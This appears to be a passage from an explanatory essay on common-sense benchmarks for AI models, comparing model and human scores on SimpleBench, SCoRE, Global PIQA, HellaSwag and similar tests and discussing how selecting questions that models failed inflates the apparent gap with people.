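GPT-4o's 17.8% is about what guessing among six options would give. The contrast is more striking for GPT-5.2, which beat the best human applicant to one of the most selective universities in Japan. Aigazine reports that it scored 38 points lower on SimpleBench than nine people with high-school mathematics. The model versions in the last row may not match exactly, because the SimpleBench scores date from September and the Korean exam from November, but the gap with people had closed by then.

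SCoRE shows how uneven the older models were. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 69.8%, while the human testers averaged 82.4%. GPT-4o correctly answered about 67% of the questions about animals, plants and other natural things, but only 29% of the questions about who sits or stands where, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. People scored 85% on these position questions. On questions about time, another OpenAI model, o1-mini, beat the average person by about six points. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are evidence only about the earlier gap.

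*Global PIQA* reports results for newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of them averaged more than 90% on both the local and the translated questions, but scores varied widely between languages. On the translated questions, even the best commercial model scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best.

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, is a much easier test. It gives 18 models 544 elementary tasks, many of them with pictures. One task shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of the tasks right on a single try. The tasks come in families of four close variants. On a stricter score, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants,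 the same five models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

As with CircularEval, occasional slips are enough to cause a drop like this, and people make slips too. But the remaining errors matter if a model will be counting stock or reading signs all day without supervision.

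### Missing knowledge, or questions chosen because models failed

A model may score low on a common-sense benchmark because it lacks knowledge that everybody has, or because the test's makers picked questions that models get wrong.

Choosing questions because a model missed them can create a large gap between the model and people even when the model makes few mistakes. Suppose a model answers 95% of everyday questions correctly, and a researcher tries 1,000 questions and keeps the 50 it missed. The model has scored 0% on those 50. If its mistakes were random, it will score about 95% on a second try. If it makes the same mistakes every time, it will score 0% again, though it still knows the answers to 95% of everyday questions. People will look far better on the same 50 questions because the questions weren't selected from their mistakes.

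HellaSwag replaced SWAG, a common-sense benchmark that had stopped being difficult almost at once. *HellaSwag* reports that people scored 88% on SWAG and the best models less than 60%, until a new model called BERT reached 86%. For the replacement, a program was used to find wrong endings that models of the time would choose. People scored about 95% on it and the models of 2019 less than 50%. The models' lower scores were due to the new wrong endings rather than any loss of common sense.

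SimpleBench was also meant to challenge current models while staying easy for people, as Epoch AI notes. Its early scores therefore show that such questions existed and that people could answer them, but not how often a person using GPT-4o for ordinary purposes would have come across one.

Kelly and colleagues report that they kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Even if every model had only a 2% chance of a mistake on each try, about a third of all questions would pass this filter, because each question gets 20 tries in total. They also required that a failure look absurd, and they started from embarrassing examples that people had shared on social media.

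Their results favour the selection reading for the best current models. The top five models could solve at least one version of the task in every family when given several tries, so they had the ability but applied it unreliably. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers involved pictures, where a model might miscount the steaming mugs even though it presumably knows what steam is.

Models also struggled with pictures in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a test of what people take in from a scene without thinking. One photograph shows a team of horses pulling a plough, and the question is whether the chains are bearing its weight. They are, since they are taut. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said on all three attempts that the chains hung slack. The error is consistent, but it looks like a failure to see the chains properly.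 Elorian also chose its examples to show off the test, so we can't use them to judge how common such errors are.

Missing knowledge is a better explanation in some languages. *Global PIQA* mostly let native speakers write what they liked, without keeping only the questions that models failed. For Lingala, a language of central Africa, the best model scored 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. The true gap is wider than 20 points, because the translated questions have four options and the local ones only two. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 89% of the translated answers and 44% of the local ones. The same calculation for Plateau Malagasy, from Madagascar, gives 93% and 52%. The models could evidently read both languages and reason about everyday objects in them, so they probably lacked local knowledge. Each language has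 only 100 local questions, and some writers may have written harder ones than others, but the gaps seem too large to put down to either.

Models show much less sign of missing knowledge in English, and probably in Mandarin. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, averaged 91% on the translated questions in languages with plenty of text online, and larger commercial models scored higher. FoundaBench's concern about whether models know what Chinese people know from everyday life was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but today it would apply more to the everyday knowledge of Lingala speakers.

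Examiners choose questions that many candidates will miss, so exam benchmarks collect questions that are hard for people, while SimpleBench collects questions that were hard for models. Models look superhuman on exams and foolish on SimpleBench, but some of that contrast would remain even if models and people were equally capable overall. A fairer test would sample the questions people face in a week, regardless of who gets them wrong.

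### Whether the two kinds of score rise together

FoundaBench tested the same seven models on school questions and common-sense questions. Models that did better at school subjects nearly always did better at common sense too. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.96 between school subjects and common-sense knowledge, and 0.89 between school subjects and common-sense reasoning.

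Seven models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4 will tend to line up like this on almost any test, much as children of five, ten and fifteen would. The link is looser among models that are closer in ability. On SimpleBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 56.7%, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 53.2% and 45.8%, even though GPT-5.2 was certainly not weak on exams. The settings may have differed between these runs.

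GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by more than 130 marks out of 750 on GAOKAO-Bench's science subjects, but their commonsensicality scores were close in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, at 78.4% for a version of GPT-4 and 76.8% for GPT-3.5. Across 24 models, the study also found no significant correlation between commonsensicality and how often users preferred a model's replies in blind comparisons. The correlation was 0.22, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.57.

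The SimpleBench paper suggests that GPT-4o did badly on the benchmark because OpenAI had tuned it for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning. The paper does not test this explanation, and later models improved at mathematics, coding and SimpleBench together.

Common-sense tests don't agree closely with one another either, as Zan and colleagues found for small models. Seven models appear in both SCoRE and SimpleBench's leaderboard, and the rank correlation between their scores is only about 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini came third of the seven on SCoRE and sixth on SimpleBench, perhaps because a model trained to reason at length does well on SCoRE's long chains of simple steps but misses SimpleBench's trick questions when it starts calculating too soon. An exam score that predicts results on SCoRE may therefore not predict results on SimpleBench.
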